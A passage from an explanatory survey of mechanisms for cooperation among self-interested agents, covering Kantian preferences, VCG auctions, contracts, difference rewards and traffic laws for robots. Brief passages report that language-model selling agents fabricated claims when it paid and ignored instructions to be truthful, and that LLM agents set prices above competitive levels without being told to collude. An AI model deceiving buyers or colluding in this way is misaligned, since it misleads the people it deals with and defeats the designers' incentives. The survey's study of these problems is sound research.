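Grillo proposes calling contributions alike when they give both players the same gain over the selfish outcome. In this example the poorer player would give 0.1875 and the richer 1.8125, and each would gain 0.125. The drawback of this fix is that it requires comparing one player's utility with another's, which Roemer's definitions do not.

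### Homo moralis

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe agents that are only partly Kantian. An agent's utility is

(1 − *k*) × (its actual payoff) + *k* × (its payoff if the other agent did the same as it does)

where *k*, the *degree of morality*, runs from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for a fully Kantian one. With the robots' payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this gives:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
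|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2(1 − *k*) + 2*k* = 2 | 0(1 − *k*) + 2*k* = 2*k* |
| Defect | 3(1 − *k*) + 1*k* = 3 − 2*k* | 1(1 − *k*) + 1*k* = 1 |

If the partner cooperates, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 ≥ 3 − 2*k*, or *k* ≥ ½. If the partner defects, the condition is 2*k* ≥ 1, which is the same. Above ½ the agent always cooperates, and at exactly ½ it is indifferent. (Istrate writes that homo moralis defects in this game unless *k* = 1, but that does not follow from the formula.) With other payoffs, agents may randomise over a range of *k*. When Alger and Weibull replace 3, 2, 1 and 0 with 7, 5, 3 and 2, two such agents defect if *k* is at most ¼, cooperate if it is at least 2/3, and randomise in between, cooperating more often as *k* rises.

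The formula also solves Hi-Lo. If the partner chooses Low, High scores 2*k* and Low scores 1, so an agent with *k* above ½ chooses High whatever it expects the partner to do. This result bears on the "incompatibility claim", which is what *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning* calls the view of most team-reasoning theorists that no credible change to the payoffs can reproduce what team reasoning recommends. The claim holds for any agent that cares only about what the members receive. If the partner is at the south door (Low), going north (High) lowers both payoffs from 1 to 0, and no mixture of selfishness and concern for the partner makes that attractive. Homo moralis can still prefer High because its utility also depends on how an outcome came about. When the robots choose different doors and both get 0, the one that chose High scores the result at 2*k* and the one that chose Low scores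 it at *k*. A designer can therefore build something close to team reasoning into a program that maximises a single number, if that number can depend on more than payoffs.

### Preferences that depend on other agents' preferences

In *Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents*, Wynn Stirling, James Archibald and Matthew Nokleby liken a social welfare function to a mathematical "dictator" that imposes one set of values on everyone. They wanted group preferences to come from the members' dealings with one another instead, so their agents have *conditional preferences*. For example, one agent might choose a car's model and another its colour. The first may prefer a convertible if the second prefers red, and a sedan if the second prefers green. It can state this without knowing what the second agent wants or promising to go along with it.

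Four axioms govern these preferences:

1. Agents may make their preferences conditional on those of others.
2. Any group preference must arise from the members' interactions.
3. The same information, framed differently, must lead to the same decision.
4. No member may have to sacrifice its own welfare to the group in every situation.

Stirling and his co-authors prove that preferences of this kind combine in the way probabilities do. In an example with invented numbers, the colour agent puts 0.6 on red and 0.4 on green. The model agent puts 0.9 on a convertible if the colour agent prefers red and 0.2 if it prefers green. The pair's preference for a red convertible is then 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and for a green sedan it is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The model agent's own preference for a convertible is the sum of the pair's preferences for a red one and a green one, 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62.

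The agents also accept any action that is good enough, not only the best one. Each agent weighs how well an action serves its purpose against the action's drawbacks, and keeps every action that meets its standard. In an example with five cars, a maximiser picks the one with the highest total score, while this test keeps three, including that one. An agent that lowers its standard keeps more actions, which leaves more room for compromise.

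In Hi-Lo, though, conditional preferences alone don't settle what the robots choose, because each robot's preference for High or Low depends on the other's. One robot also needs an unconditional preference for High, which a designer has to add, whereas team reasoning derives it from the payoffs.

### Low regret and efficient play

A definition by Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, is about results and leaves the reasoning open. It applies to two agents that play a known game repeatedly. An agent's *regret* is the difference between what the best single action would have earned against the partner's actual moves and what the agent did earn. A *socially intelligent* agent meets two conditions, each with high probability. Its average regret is close to zero against every possible partner, and when it plays with another agent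 of its class, their payoffs come close to those of a Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both. (A more lenient version measures regret against an agent that always plays the best reply to the partner's record so far.)

Loftin and colleagues explain the second condition with a game that has the same payoffs as Hi-Lo. Two agents that always chose Low would have no regret, since neither could do better by switching alone, but they would get only half the available payoff.

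Loftin and colleagues show that such agents can exist by constructing one. It starts by playing its part in an agreed convention, such as High, and tracks its regret. If its partner always chooses Low, the agent earns 1 less per round than it would by choosing Low itself. Once its total regret passes a threshold, it switches permanently to a learning rule that guarantees low regret, and eventually it chooses Low as well.

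The definition does not lead agents to cooperate in social dilemmas. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each round of cooperation earns 1 less than defecting against the same move would have, so an agent can keep its average regret low only by defecting nearly all the time. Regret is calculated with the partner's moves held fixed, so it leaves out the benefit of keeping the partner cooperative. The efficiency condition does not help, because mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium.

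### Partners who reason differently

A fully Kantian robot that meets a selfish one in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates and gets 0. In Hi-Lo, if its partner always goes to the south door, the Kantian robot still goes north and both get 0. A selfish robot that knew its partner's habit would go south, and both would get 1. A team reasoner of Bacharach's kind would also go south, because it treats a partner that does not identify with the group as part of the circumstances.

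Alger and Weibull give a similar example, which can be applied to two robots meeting at a narrow doorway. If one goes first and the other waits, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both go or both wait, they get 0. In a building where every other robot always goes first, a selfish newcomer waits, getting 1 while the other robot gets 2. A fully Kantian newcomer chooses what would be best if both robots did the same, so it tosses a coin to decide whether to go or wait. On average it gets ½ and the other robot gets 1, so both do worse than when the newcomer is selfish.

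*Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization* finds that Kantian agents have an advantage over Nash players when they can tell whom they are dealing with, and that selection favours the Nash players otherwise. In Alger and Weibull's model, agents can't see each other's preferences, but they may meet their own kind more often than by chance. The degree of morality that evolution favours equals the strength of this tendency, which is 0 if pairs form at random and ½ between siblings.

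### Can a selfish agent adopt the rule?

A selfish agent that sees team reasoners do well together has a reason to become one, but it would do better still by letting its partner believe it had and then defecting. Gold and Colman see a deeper obstacle. Instrumental reasoning finds means to given ends, so it has to start from someone's ends, and an agent that asks whether to think as "I" or as "we" has already taken the point of view of "I". They conclude that a case for identifying with the group must rest on something other than instrumental reasoning, such as morality. They don't take the individual's standpoint for granted either, because strictly speaking a momentary self makes each choice, and most people think that a person's momentary selves should serve the whole person.

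Hofstadter's *superrationality* seems to offer a way round this. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) quotes his argument that if reasoning determines an answer, all ideal reasoners will reach the same one. Two such players in the Prisoner's Dilemma must therefore either both cooperate or both defect, and each selfishly prefers that both cooperate. Gold and Colman report that most decision theorists think this confuses correlation with causation. My choice may be evidence of yours, but it does not cause yours, and if you are going to cooperate, I still gain by defecting.

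With software, an owner chooses the program before the game begins, and programs may be able to read one another. Istrate suggests that a Kantian agent could protect itself by following its program only if all the others have the same one. For example, a program could cooperate if its partner's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. Two copies of this program get 2 each. Against a program that always defects, it gets 1, which is the most any program can get against that opponent. A purely selfish owner who expects the other side to use this program can do no better than to submit it too, because the other side would defect against any different program, which would then get at most 1.

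The owners still need to choose the same code. If different companies wrote programs to this plan, the texts would differ somewhere, so neither program would recognize the other as a match and both would defect. Istrate notes that accepting programs that do the same thing requires a definition of "the same", and several are possible. Socially intelligent agents have a similar problem. According to Loftin and colleagues, the members of one class could open with a secret sequence of moves and cooperate only with partners that complete it, so even an outsider willing to cooperate could not learn the sequence in time.

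## Self-interested agents under designed incentives

A company can promise that its robot gives weight to other robots' delays, but its rivals cannot inspect the program, and the company gains if they believe a false promise. The building's rules, however, are open to everyone. If those rules make the selfish choice also the best one for the group, nobody needs to know the goals of anyone else's robot. This is the strongest reason to leave agents selfish and make the rule designer responsible for welfare.

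Rosenschein and Zlotkin argued for this approach in *Rules of Encounter* (1994). They imagined competing manufacturers who agree on how their products will negotiate, while each controls its own product's strategy. The book grew out of articles from the previous nine years, according to Hebrew University's page on its early multi-agent research.

One example is a telephone that collects price bids from several companies before each long-distance call and picks the lowest. Suppose three companies can carry the call at a cost of 18, 20 and 23 cents a minute. If the winner receives its own bid, the cheapest company has a reason to guess its rivals' costs and bid just below them. It may bid 21 cents and lose to the company that bids 20, so a carrier with higher costs handles the call. If the winner instead receives the second-lowest bid, a company's bid affects whether it wins but not how much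 it receives, so it cannot gain by bidding anything other than its true cost. The 18-cent company wins and receives 20 cents a minute. The caller pays 2 cents a minute more than the winner's cost, and no company needs to find out what the others' costs are.

### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism

*Mechanism design* is the study of rules that combine the private preferences of several agents into one decision. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) defines a mechanism as a rule for choosing an outcome based on the values that agents report, together with a payment for each agent. An agent's utility is the value it gets from the outcome minus the payment it makes. The mechanism is *incentive compatible* if no agent can ever do better by misreporting its values.

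The best-known family of such mechanisms is Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG), named after three economists. In its usual form, a VCG mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value, then charges each agent for the harm its presence does to the others. The charge is the highest total value the others could have had without that agent, minus the total they get under the chosen outcome.

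Suppose three robots need a charging point at either the north or the south end of a corridor. Their values, in money, are:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 10 | 0 |
| Robot B | 0 | 6 |
| Robot C | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 9 |

If all three report truthfully, the charging point goes north. Without A, it would have gone south, giving B and C a combined value of 9. They get 0 from the north site, so A pays 9 and has a net gain of 1. Removing only B or only C would not change the choice, so neither of them pays.

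B could move the charging point south by claiming that south is worth 8 to it, which would raise the total for south to 11. B would get its true value of 6 but pay 7, because the others report a total value of 10 for north and only 3 for south. It would therefore lose 1 overall. A cannot reduce its payment by misreporting its value, because the payment depends only on what B and C report. If A claims less than 9 for north, the charging point goes south and A loses its gain of 1.

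The same reasoning applies to any number of agents and outcomes. An agent's utility is its own value plus the others' reported values, minus the total the others could have had without it. The agent cannot influence the amount subtracted, so it does best when its own value plus the others' reported values is as high as possible. If the agent reports truthfully, the mechanism picks the outcome that maximises this sum.

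VCG depends on payments. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which states that no reasonable non-dictatorial rule for choosing among three or more alternatives can in general prevent strategic misreporting. VCG avoids this result by assuming that every agent can weigh outcomes against money.

Ng and colleagues extended VCG to learning agents that act over many steps. Before each step, every agent reports how much it values each possible joint action, including the later consequences it expects. In one example, two agents stand at a tunnel leading to a treasure, and only one can enter. The treasure is worth 100 to the first agent and 90 to the second. If they report these values, the first enters, pays 90 and gains 10. If the first deducts the payment it expects and reports only 10, while the second still reports 90, the second gets the treasure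 even though it values it less. If both make the deduction, they report 10 and 0, and the first enters again. The agents therefore have to account for future payments in the same way. In the extended mechanism, truth-telling is guaranteed to be an agent's best strategy only if the others are truthful too.

Language-model agents raise a more basic difficulty. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* ran a sealed-bid VCG auction among them and found that truthfulness depended on the model, although no bidder can gain by lying in such an auction. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that VCG fails for such agents because their preferences change with the prompt, and under some prompts an agent does better by misreporting them. The proof that truth-telling is optimal still holds for any fixed set of values, but a prompted model does not have one.

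Other recent work applies mechanism design to language models' output. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) describes auctions whose outcome is a generated text. A language model represents each bidder, and bidding truthfully is in a bidder's interest if a higher bid always moves the text closer to that model's preferences.

### Payments that do not balance, and collusion

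In the corridor example, A's payment of 9 has to go outside the group. If B and C shared it equally, B could raise its claim from 6 to 6.9, which would raise A's payment to 9.9 and B's share from 4.5 to 4.95. The charging point would still go north, but B would have a reason to lie. If an outsider keeps the money, the three robots together are left with 1, compared with 9 if the charging point had gone south. VCG therefore maximises total welfare only if the total includes whoever receives the payments.

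The mechanism also assumes that agents misreport alone. If B and C each claim that south is worth 10, the total for south is 20 and the charging point goes there. Without B, the other two would have reported 10 for either end, so B appears to cause them no loss and pays 0. C pays 0 for the same reason, and total welfare falls from 10 to 9. For auctions of several items, however, *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) finds that colluding bidders win no more items than they would by bidding honestly, and that collusion lowers welfare substantially only when the coalition is large.

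Agents may also collude without any agreement. According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, language-model agents set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, as did earlier agents that used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. But *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) finds that learners in the same market converged to competitive prices when they avoided dominated actions, which are actions that do worse than some other action whatever the competitors do. However, the designer of a market in an open system cannot choose how the sellers' agents learn.

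### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Trade between one buyer and one seller is among the simplest cases a mechanism can face, and even there a designer cannot have everything. In the words of Segal-Halevi and Hassidim (2017), in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices*, the theorem concerns "a single buyer and a single seller", and it rules out any mechanism with all four of these properties:

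- Honest reporting is in each trader's interest.
- Participation is voluntary, so neither trader expects to lose by taking part.
- The budget balances without money from outside.
- Trade takes place whenever the buyer values the good more than the seller does.

VCG can require an outside subsidy to keep both traders honest. Suppose the good is worth 4 to the seller and 10 to the buyer, and nobody pays if there is no trade. Ng and colleagues' version of the mechanism charges the buyer the seller's value, 4, and pays the seller the buyer's value, 10. Someone else has to supply the other 6, which is the whole gain from the trade.

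*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that no payment rule avoids the problem if the buyer's and seller's ranges of possible values overlap and every value within each range is possible. If each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an outsider has to contribute at least 1/6 on average, which equals the average gain from all worthwhile trades.

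Without a subsidy, the best possible mechanism lets the good change hands only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. In a simple game that achieves this, each trader names a price, and they trade at the average of the two if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with a value of 0.4 asks about 0.52 and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they miss a trade worth 0.2. The mechanism prevents 7/16 of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so the loss is about 16% of the potential gains.

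The theorem has exceptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example with a seller whose value is either 1 or 4 and a buyer whose value is either 0 or 3, where a fixed price of 2 leads to trade exactly when trade is worthwhile. Segal-Halevi and Hassidim show that the impossibility also disappears for a single item if the price is set externally and the mechanism has to carry out only the trades that both sides accept at that price. The impossibility returns with several units or several kinds of goods. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, Figueroa and Skreta (2026) study the conditions under which two traders with two assets can trade efficiently.

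### Difference rewards

A designer who trains all the agents can set their rewards directly. Paying every agent the group's result makes their interests identical, but it teaches each agent little about its own part, because an idle agent earns as much as a useful one. A *difference reward* pays each agent the group's result minus the result without that agent:

*D*ᵢ = *G*(all agents) − *G*(all agents except *i*)

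*The Trace Is the State* (2026) cites a 2001 paper by Wolpert and Tumer for a version that replaces the agent's action with a fixed default instead of removing the agent. In both versions, the agent's actions don't affect the amount subtracted, so an action that raises the group's result by 1 also raises the agent's reward by 1.

Suppose three robots map a building and the team scores 1 for each wing that at least one of them maps. Robots 1 and 2 both map the east wing and robot 3 maps the west, for a score of 2. Robot 3's difference reward is 2 − 1 = 1, and the others each get 2 − 2 = 0. If robot 1 maps the north wing instead, the team's score rises to 3 and robot 1's reward rises to 1. VCG payments likewise leave each agent with a net gain equal to what it adds to the group's total. In the corridor example, A's net gain of 1 is the group's total of 10 minus the 9 that the others could have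 had without A.

The zeros for robots 1 and 2 can be misleading, because the team needs at least one of them. *Shapley values* account for this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join. Robots 1 and 2 then get ½ each, and robot 3 still gets 1.

Researchers now use both methods to train teams of language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit in training, covers 69 papers, six of them on multiple agents. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) introduces one such method, CCPO, for pairs such as a "Thinker" that proposes reasoning and a "Solver" that gives the final answer. CCPO estimates how the joint result would change without one agent's contribution. With robots, such a comparison usually requires a simulator. *The Trace Is the State* points out that for some language-model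 teams, the written record contains everything that affects what happens next, so a designer can go back to any message, change it and run the rest again.

Difference rewards suit a team with one designer. But a company that sends its robot into someone else's building decides what the robot maximises, so the building's owner can influence the robot only through payments or penalties that the company cares about.

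### Contracts between learning agents

Agents with different owners can also change their incentives. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let one agent propose a contract that moves rewards between agents depending on what they do. Any agent can veto it. If all accept, each can still act as it likes, but the transfers happen automatically.

Their first example is the two robots' Prisoner's Dilemma with 3 subtracted from every payoff. The contract makes a defector pay 1.5 to a cooperator, and if both defect, the payments cancel. With the robots' original numbers, this gives:

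| | Column robot cooperates | Column robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row robot cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Row robot defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other robot does. Both robots also want the contract, because without it they would defect and get 1 each. Joint acceptance matters because payments that each agent can promise on its own do not produce cooperation in this game, according to earlier theory cited in *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that tests such mechanisms on language-model agents.

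In a larger test called Cleanup, agents eat apples that grow only if a nearby river is clean. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others. Contracts let one agent offer another a payment for every polluted square it cleans. Christoffersen and colleagues report that agents trained with their method did about as well as, or better than, a single controller of all the agents.

They also prove that, if agents can observe everything and write sufficiently detailed contracts, every equilibrium without empty threats (such as refusing to clean even when paid enough) maximises total welfare. However, the proposer takes the whole gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it can demand a fee of 1 for signing, which leaves it with 3 and its partner with 1, the same as the partner would get without the contract.

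Davoust and Rovatsos (2020), in *Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games*, instead give each agent what it would have had without the contract plus an equal share of the surplus. The payoffs of all other outcomes follow the same proportions. For the two robots, this produces the table above. Such a contract exists for every game if the aim is the highest total, although the proof assumes that all agents know each other's utilities and can predict how the game would go without a contract.

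Contracts can fail to achieve other aims, such as equality. Suppose one robot alone chooses between an outcome that gives it 5 and its partner 0, and one that gives each of them 2. An egalitarian prefers the equal outcome. But the first robot would refuse a contract that guaranteed its partner 2, because it would get at most 3 under the contract and 5 without it.

Transfers can also replace concern for others. If each robot must pass a fixed share of its payoff to the other, its incentives are the same as if it gave the other's payoff that much social weight. Two selfish robots in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore cooperate if each passes on more than a third of its payoff. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) looks for the smallest transfer that is enough for cooperation in a given social dilemma.

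In the newest work, agents write the contracts themselves. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of language-model agents cross a board of coloured squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for each move. An agent earned 20 points for reaching the goal and 5 for each chip left over. In one version, agents could promise to pay for each other's later moves and then break the promise. In others they first negotiated a contract, which took one of three forms:

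- a list of squares and payers that a program enforced
- the text of the negotiation, which another language model interpreted at each move
- a transfer of up to 20 points when an agent reached the goal

Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could improve cooperation beyond what ordinary trading achieved. Under ordinary trading, agents had done poorly on boards where only one of them needed help, because swapping chips leaves the stronger agent no better off. A contract can give the stronger agent a reason to help by promising it a share of the weaker agent's points.

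### Team tasks and tempting outside offers

*The Influence of Social Norms and Social Consciousness on Intention Reconciliation* (Grosz, Kraus and colleagues, 2002) combines outside incentives with inner concern for the group. Its simulation, SPIRE, models a team such as the staff who maintain an office's computers. In most runs, 60 agents worked together for 52 weeks. Each week a scheduler assigned them 2,000 tasks worth between 5 and 100, and randomly chosen agents received about 600 outside offers worth between 100 and 195. To accept an offer, an agent had to *default* on a team task scheduled for the same time.

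If another agent was free, it took over the task and earned the task's value. Otherwise the task went undone. The default imposed a cost on the team in both cases, and a higher one if nobody could step in. All members shared this cost equally, but the defaulter kept the whole value of the offer.

Two policies discouraged defaults. Both used a score that the system updated each week. Under the *ranking policy* it was:

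new score = 0.5 × old score − *d* − 5*D*

Here *d* is the number of defaults with an available replacement, and *D* is the number without one. An agent with a score of −4 that defaults twice with a replacement and once without one drops to −2 − 2 − 5 = −9. If it then behaves well for two weeks, its score recovers to −2.25. The agent with the highest score received the ten most valuable tasks, the next agent received the next ten, and so on. The scheduler assigned the remaining tasks at random.

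Under the *discount policy*, all assignments were random, but an agent's pay for ten of its tasks was reduced according to its own record and, to a lesser extent, the team's. Here a higher score meant a worse record, and each default added 1 to the score, or 1.1 without a replacement. Ignoring the team's record, an agent with a score of 0 received full pay for those tasks, one with a score of 5 about half, and one with a score of 10 about 4%.

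An agent compared its income from defaulting now, minus its share of the team's cost, with the income it expected to lose later. Some agents also weighed the "brownie points" that Glass and Grosz devised. These points privately record how good a team member an agent has been and don't affect its tasks or pay. An agent that turns down an offer gains points equal to the offer's value divided by the task's value. An agent that defaults loses points equal to the square of the task's value, divided by the offer's value. If the task is worth 50 and the offer is worth 100, an agent gains 2 points by staying loyal and loses 25 by defaulting.

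To combine points with money, the agent divides each by the larger of its two possible values and then takes a weighted average. Suppose it has 100 points, which would fall to 75 if it defaults and rise to 102 if it stays loyal, and it expects a total income of 200 if it defaults and 190 if it stays loyal. Defaulting scores 1 for income and 75/102, or about 0.74, for points. Staying loyal scores 0.95 for income and 1 for points. With a weight of 0.1 on points, defaulting has the higher combined score, 0.97 compared with 0.96. With a weight of 0.3, loyalty has the higher score, 0.97 compared with 0.92.

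More loyalty did not always raise total income. In Glass and Grosz's earlier runs with 12 agents, income from team tasks rose steadily with the weight on brownie points, but total income, which includes outside offers, peaked at a weight of 0.3. Above that weight, agents turned down offers worth more than the harm defaulting would have caused. The peak disappeared when there were fewer team tasks.

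In the larger study, agents in uniform teams earned most under the ranking policy when brownie points had a weight of 0.1, but under the discount policy they earned most without brownie points. Grosz and colleagues suspect that this is because agents could predict the consequences of a default better under the discount policy. The discount depended mainly on an agent's own record, whereas under the ranking policy its future tasks also depended on how others behaved, so it could only guess how much it would lose by defaulting. Brownie points seem to have made up for agents' difficulty in estimating that loss.

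This explanation fits how agents responded to more offers. When the number of offers rose from 30% to 75% of the number of tasks, agents cut their rate of defaulting more sharply under the discount policy than under the ranking policy. The share of offers for which no replacement was free rose from 5% to 48% under the ranking policy, but only from 2% to 6% under the discount policy. Teams under the discount policy generally earned more from their tasks, but individuals earned somewhat less overall because the system discarded the income they lost to discounts.

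Grosz and colleagues then mixed agents that counted brownie points with agents that did not, under the ranking policy. They expected the agents that counted them to do better, but the others earned slightly more, because they kept the full value of their offers while the whole team shared the cost. Agents that gave less weight to future income had the same small advantage under both policies. But a team of only such free riders earned less per member than a team of responsible agents, and all agents earned more as the share of responsible ones rose.

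Grosz and colleagues conclude that designers have little to gain from building less responsible agents, which is weaker than an equilibrium because a small gain remains. Charging the defaulter the team's entire cost would remove that gain, but Grosz and colleagues expect it would practically stop agents from defaulting and significantly lower their individual incomes.

### Unobserved acts and unforeseen situations

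Penalties also work less well when an agent has little time left on the team, because a bad record can then do it little harm. When Glass and Grosz's agents knew that the team would break up after 52 weeks, they defaulted nearly three times as often in the last week as agents that did not know.

SPIRE's scheduler saw every default, and Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts likewise work only if someone can tell which agent departed from the agreed behaviour. Yu (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, studies an online marketplace that cannot check sellers' claims. Selling agents built on language models fabricated claims when doing so was profitable, and instructing them to be truthful did not reliably stop this. Yu therefore has the marketplace commit in advance to a loss of reputation that depends only on buyers' complaints and is large enough to make honesty more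 profitable than lying. This extends incentives to some acts that the marketplace cannot see, but a false claim that no buyer notices still goes unpenalised.

Incentives also fail in situations that nobody foresaw, such as the mattress on the road. The drivers could in principle negotiate a new contract or hold a VCG vote on who should stop, but the cars that would benefit may still be miles away. Contracts in ordinary language are more flexible because a judge can interpret vague terms, but the judge has nothing to interpret if the parties never discussed anything similar.

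Brownie points work without an observer because the agent keeps its own record. But Glass and Grosz's formulas cover only defaults on assigned tasks, so they would not make a driver stop for the mattress.

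## Agents that obey social laws or reason about norms

Agents with a social weight, team reasoners and selfish agents under incentives all compare utilities before they act. An agent can instead account for others by following rules, as drivers usually do when they stop at a red light without estimating how much time everyone else would lose if they drove on. In one approach, a designer rules out certain actions in advance, and the agent never considers them. In the other, the agent knows that a norm applies, decides whether to follow it, and sometimes breaks it.

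### Useful laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz define each prohibition in a social law as an action and the conditions under which no agent may take it. A prohibition removes options but makes the remaining ones more dependable. A robot that knows nothing about the other robots may collide with one when it turns left at a junction, but it can count on completing the turn if it knows that they all obey certain traffic rules.

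A *useful* law must balance these two effects. The designer first lists the *focal states*, the situations that agents may start from or want to reach, such as standing at any of a building's doors. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that will take it to any other focal state, whatever the other agents do within the law. A law that forbids nothing usually fails this test because another robot may get in the way. A law that forbids all movement prevents collisions but also fails, because no robot can get anywhere.

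The definition includes neither the sum of utilities nor how much an agent wants to reach its goal. The designer therefore doesn't have to compare one agent's utility with another's, which the weighted decision rule does require. This also makes the law's guarantee weaker. Every robot can complete its deliveries, but an urgent delivery may have to wait at a junction for a trivial one.

### Traffic laws for a grid of robots

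Shoham and Tennenholtz tried out the idea on an idealised warehouse, a grid with *n* rows and *n* columns, where *n* is even. A robot can move to a neighbouring point or stay put, and two robots collide if they are at the same point. A move takes one unit of time, except that the first move after a stop takes *c* units, where *c* is more than 1. Robots receive new destinations at unpredictable times, and each has its own programmer.

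Traffic Law 1 is for robots without any sensors. It makes them all drive round a single loop that passes through every point of the grid. They go up the rightmost column and left along the top row, then wind back and forth down the remaining rows until they rejoin the rightmost column at the bottom. Since they all move in the same direction at the same speed, none catches up with another. But on an *n*-by-*n* grid the loop has *n*² points, so a robot whose destination is the point just behind it needs *n*² − 1 steps, which is 99 on a 10-by-10 grid and 9,999 on a 100-by-100 grid. The law also determines every move, so the programmers have no choices to make.

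Robots that can detect others one point away can do much better. Traffic Law 2 lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the original one. Robots drive right along its odd rows and left along its even rows, and down its odd columns and up its even ones. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first. A robot may turn only a small, fixed number of times before it leaves the streets. A designer could instead number the robots and let them move in turn, but with *m* robots a trip could take *m* times as long, and every new arrival would disturb the schedule.

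The streets enclose square blocks, each 2*m* points wide. A robot enters its destination's block at a fixed point and waits a little longer than 2*n* units of time, so that robots ahead of it can finish. It then drives through its destination to the far corner of the block and leaves by a fixed path.

Suppose a trip would take *t* units of time on an empty grid. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that under Traffic Law 2 a robot can always complete it, without a collision, in

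*t* + 2*n* + o(*n*)

units, where o(*n*) stands for an amount that becomes negligible compared with *n* as the grid grows. The proof assumes that there are few robots compared with *n*. On a large grid, a trip of *n* steps therefore takes at most about three times as long as it would without other robots. If *n* is 1,000, that is roughly 3,000 units of time, whereas Traffic Law 1 can require 999,999 for a trip to a neighbouring point.

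Most of the delay comes from the wait inside the block. If robots can restart quickly, the designer can drop the wait, and a trip then takes only about *c* × *t*, or 1,500 units for a trip of 1,000 steps if *c* is 1.5. Shoham and Tennenholtz infer that quick acceleration might help a team of robots more than sophisticated communication.

Another of their laws suits more crowded grids and again needs no sensors. Every robot drives from a point next to the bottom right corner to the top left corner by any shortest route, then returns along the top row and down the rightmost column. On the way out, each step brings a robot one step closer to the top left corner, so a robot that set out earlier is always closer to it than one that set out later, and the two are never at the same point. A lap takes fewer than 4*n* steps, and a robot can pass through any point it chooses on the way. But if it has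 two destinations and one lies above and to the right of the other, it may need two laps.

### Why useful laws are hard to find

Shoham and Tennenholtz devised these laws by hand. They also proved that it is *NP-complete* for a program to find a useful law from a description of the agents' states, actions and possible goals. This means the problem is NP-hard, but a computer can quickly check whether a proposed law is useful. A method that always found a useful law quickly could also quickly solve every other problem in the same class, which includes many scheduling and routing problems.

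Their proof amounts to sending an agent through a series of gates, each of which can be opened by up to three actions. Every action has an opposite and works only if the law forbids that opposite, so the law can make at most one action in each pair work. A choice that opens one gate may block the only way through a later one, and 30 pairs already give more than a billion combinations of choices.

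A designer has to find a law only once, before the agents start work, which makes the result less discouraging. The problem also becomes manageable for agents made of separate components, such as one for a robot's position and one for its arm, if only a few laws affect each component. And people can often see that a law is useful without any search, as with the rule that drivers keep right.

### Laws that forbid too much

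A useful law can be stricter than necessary. *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) describes robots on a ring of stations, where each robot can see the two stations ahead of it and the two behind. A law that makes every robot always move clockwise is useful, because robots never collide and each can reach any station within a lap. But on a ring of 20 stations, a robot that needs to go back one station has to travel forward 19. It is also not allowed to pause, even if no other robot is near.

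Fitoussi and Tennenholtz call a useful law *minimal* if no other useful law imposes only part of its restrictions. The clockwise law is not minimal, because it could also let a robot stay where it is whenever the station behind it is empty. Nothing could run into that robot, since robots move only one station at a time. If there is a robot directly behind, the one in front still has to move on, so its station is free when the other arrives. Robots can still reach every station under this looser law.

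Minimal laws leave agents more room to adapt when their goals or surroundings change. A system may have several minimal laws, and Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that relaxing a given law as far as possible is NP-hard. They also value *simplicity*, meaning that agents need few abilities to follow a law. Minimality and simplicity can conflict. A robot without sensors can obey the original clockwise law, but a robot that uses the new freedom to pause must be able to see behind itself.

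### Laws that cautious agents have no reason to break

All these guarantees assume that every agent obeys. Under Traffic Law 1, a single robot that stops will be hit from behind, because the others cannot see it. Shoham and Tennenholtz left open how much damage disobedient agents could do. In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) considered agents that have different designers and will break a law if doing so benefits them.

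Tennenholtz's agents are cautious and judge an action by its worst possible outcome. This is reasonable for, say, a software company that has promised a client a certain number of finished tasks and needs to know how many it can guarantee. For such agents, a law is *stable* if it meets three conditions:

- Each agent that obeys gets at least a payoff chosen by the designer, as long as the other obeys too.
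- No forbidden action has a better worst case against an agent that obeys.
- An agent gets the same payoff from every permitted action, so it has no reason to ignore some of them.

A convention, in the narrow sense of a law that leaves each agent a single action, can be less stable than a law that leaves a choice. Suppose two rival delivery robots can each work in the north or the south of a building. A robot can also poach the rival's customers at either end. This succeeds if the rival is working at the other end and fails if the rival is there to stop it. These invented payoffs show what a robot gets:

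| | Rival works in the north | Rival works in the south |
|---|---|---|
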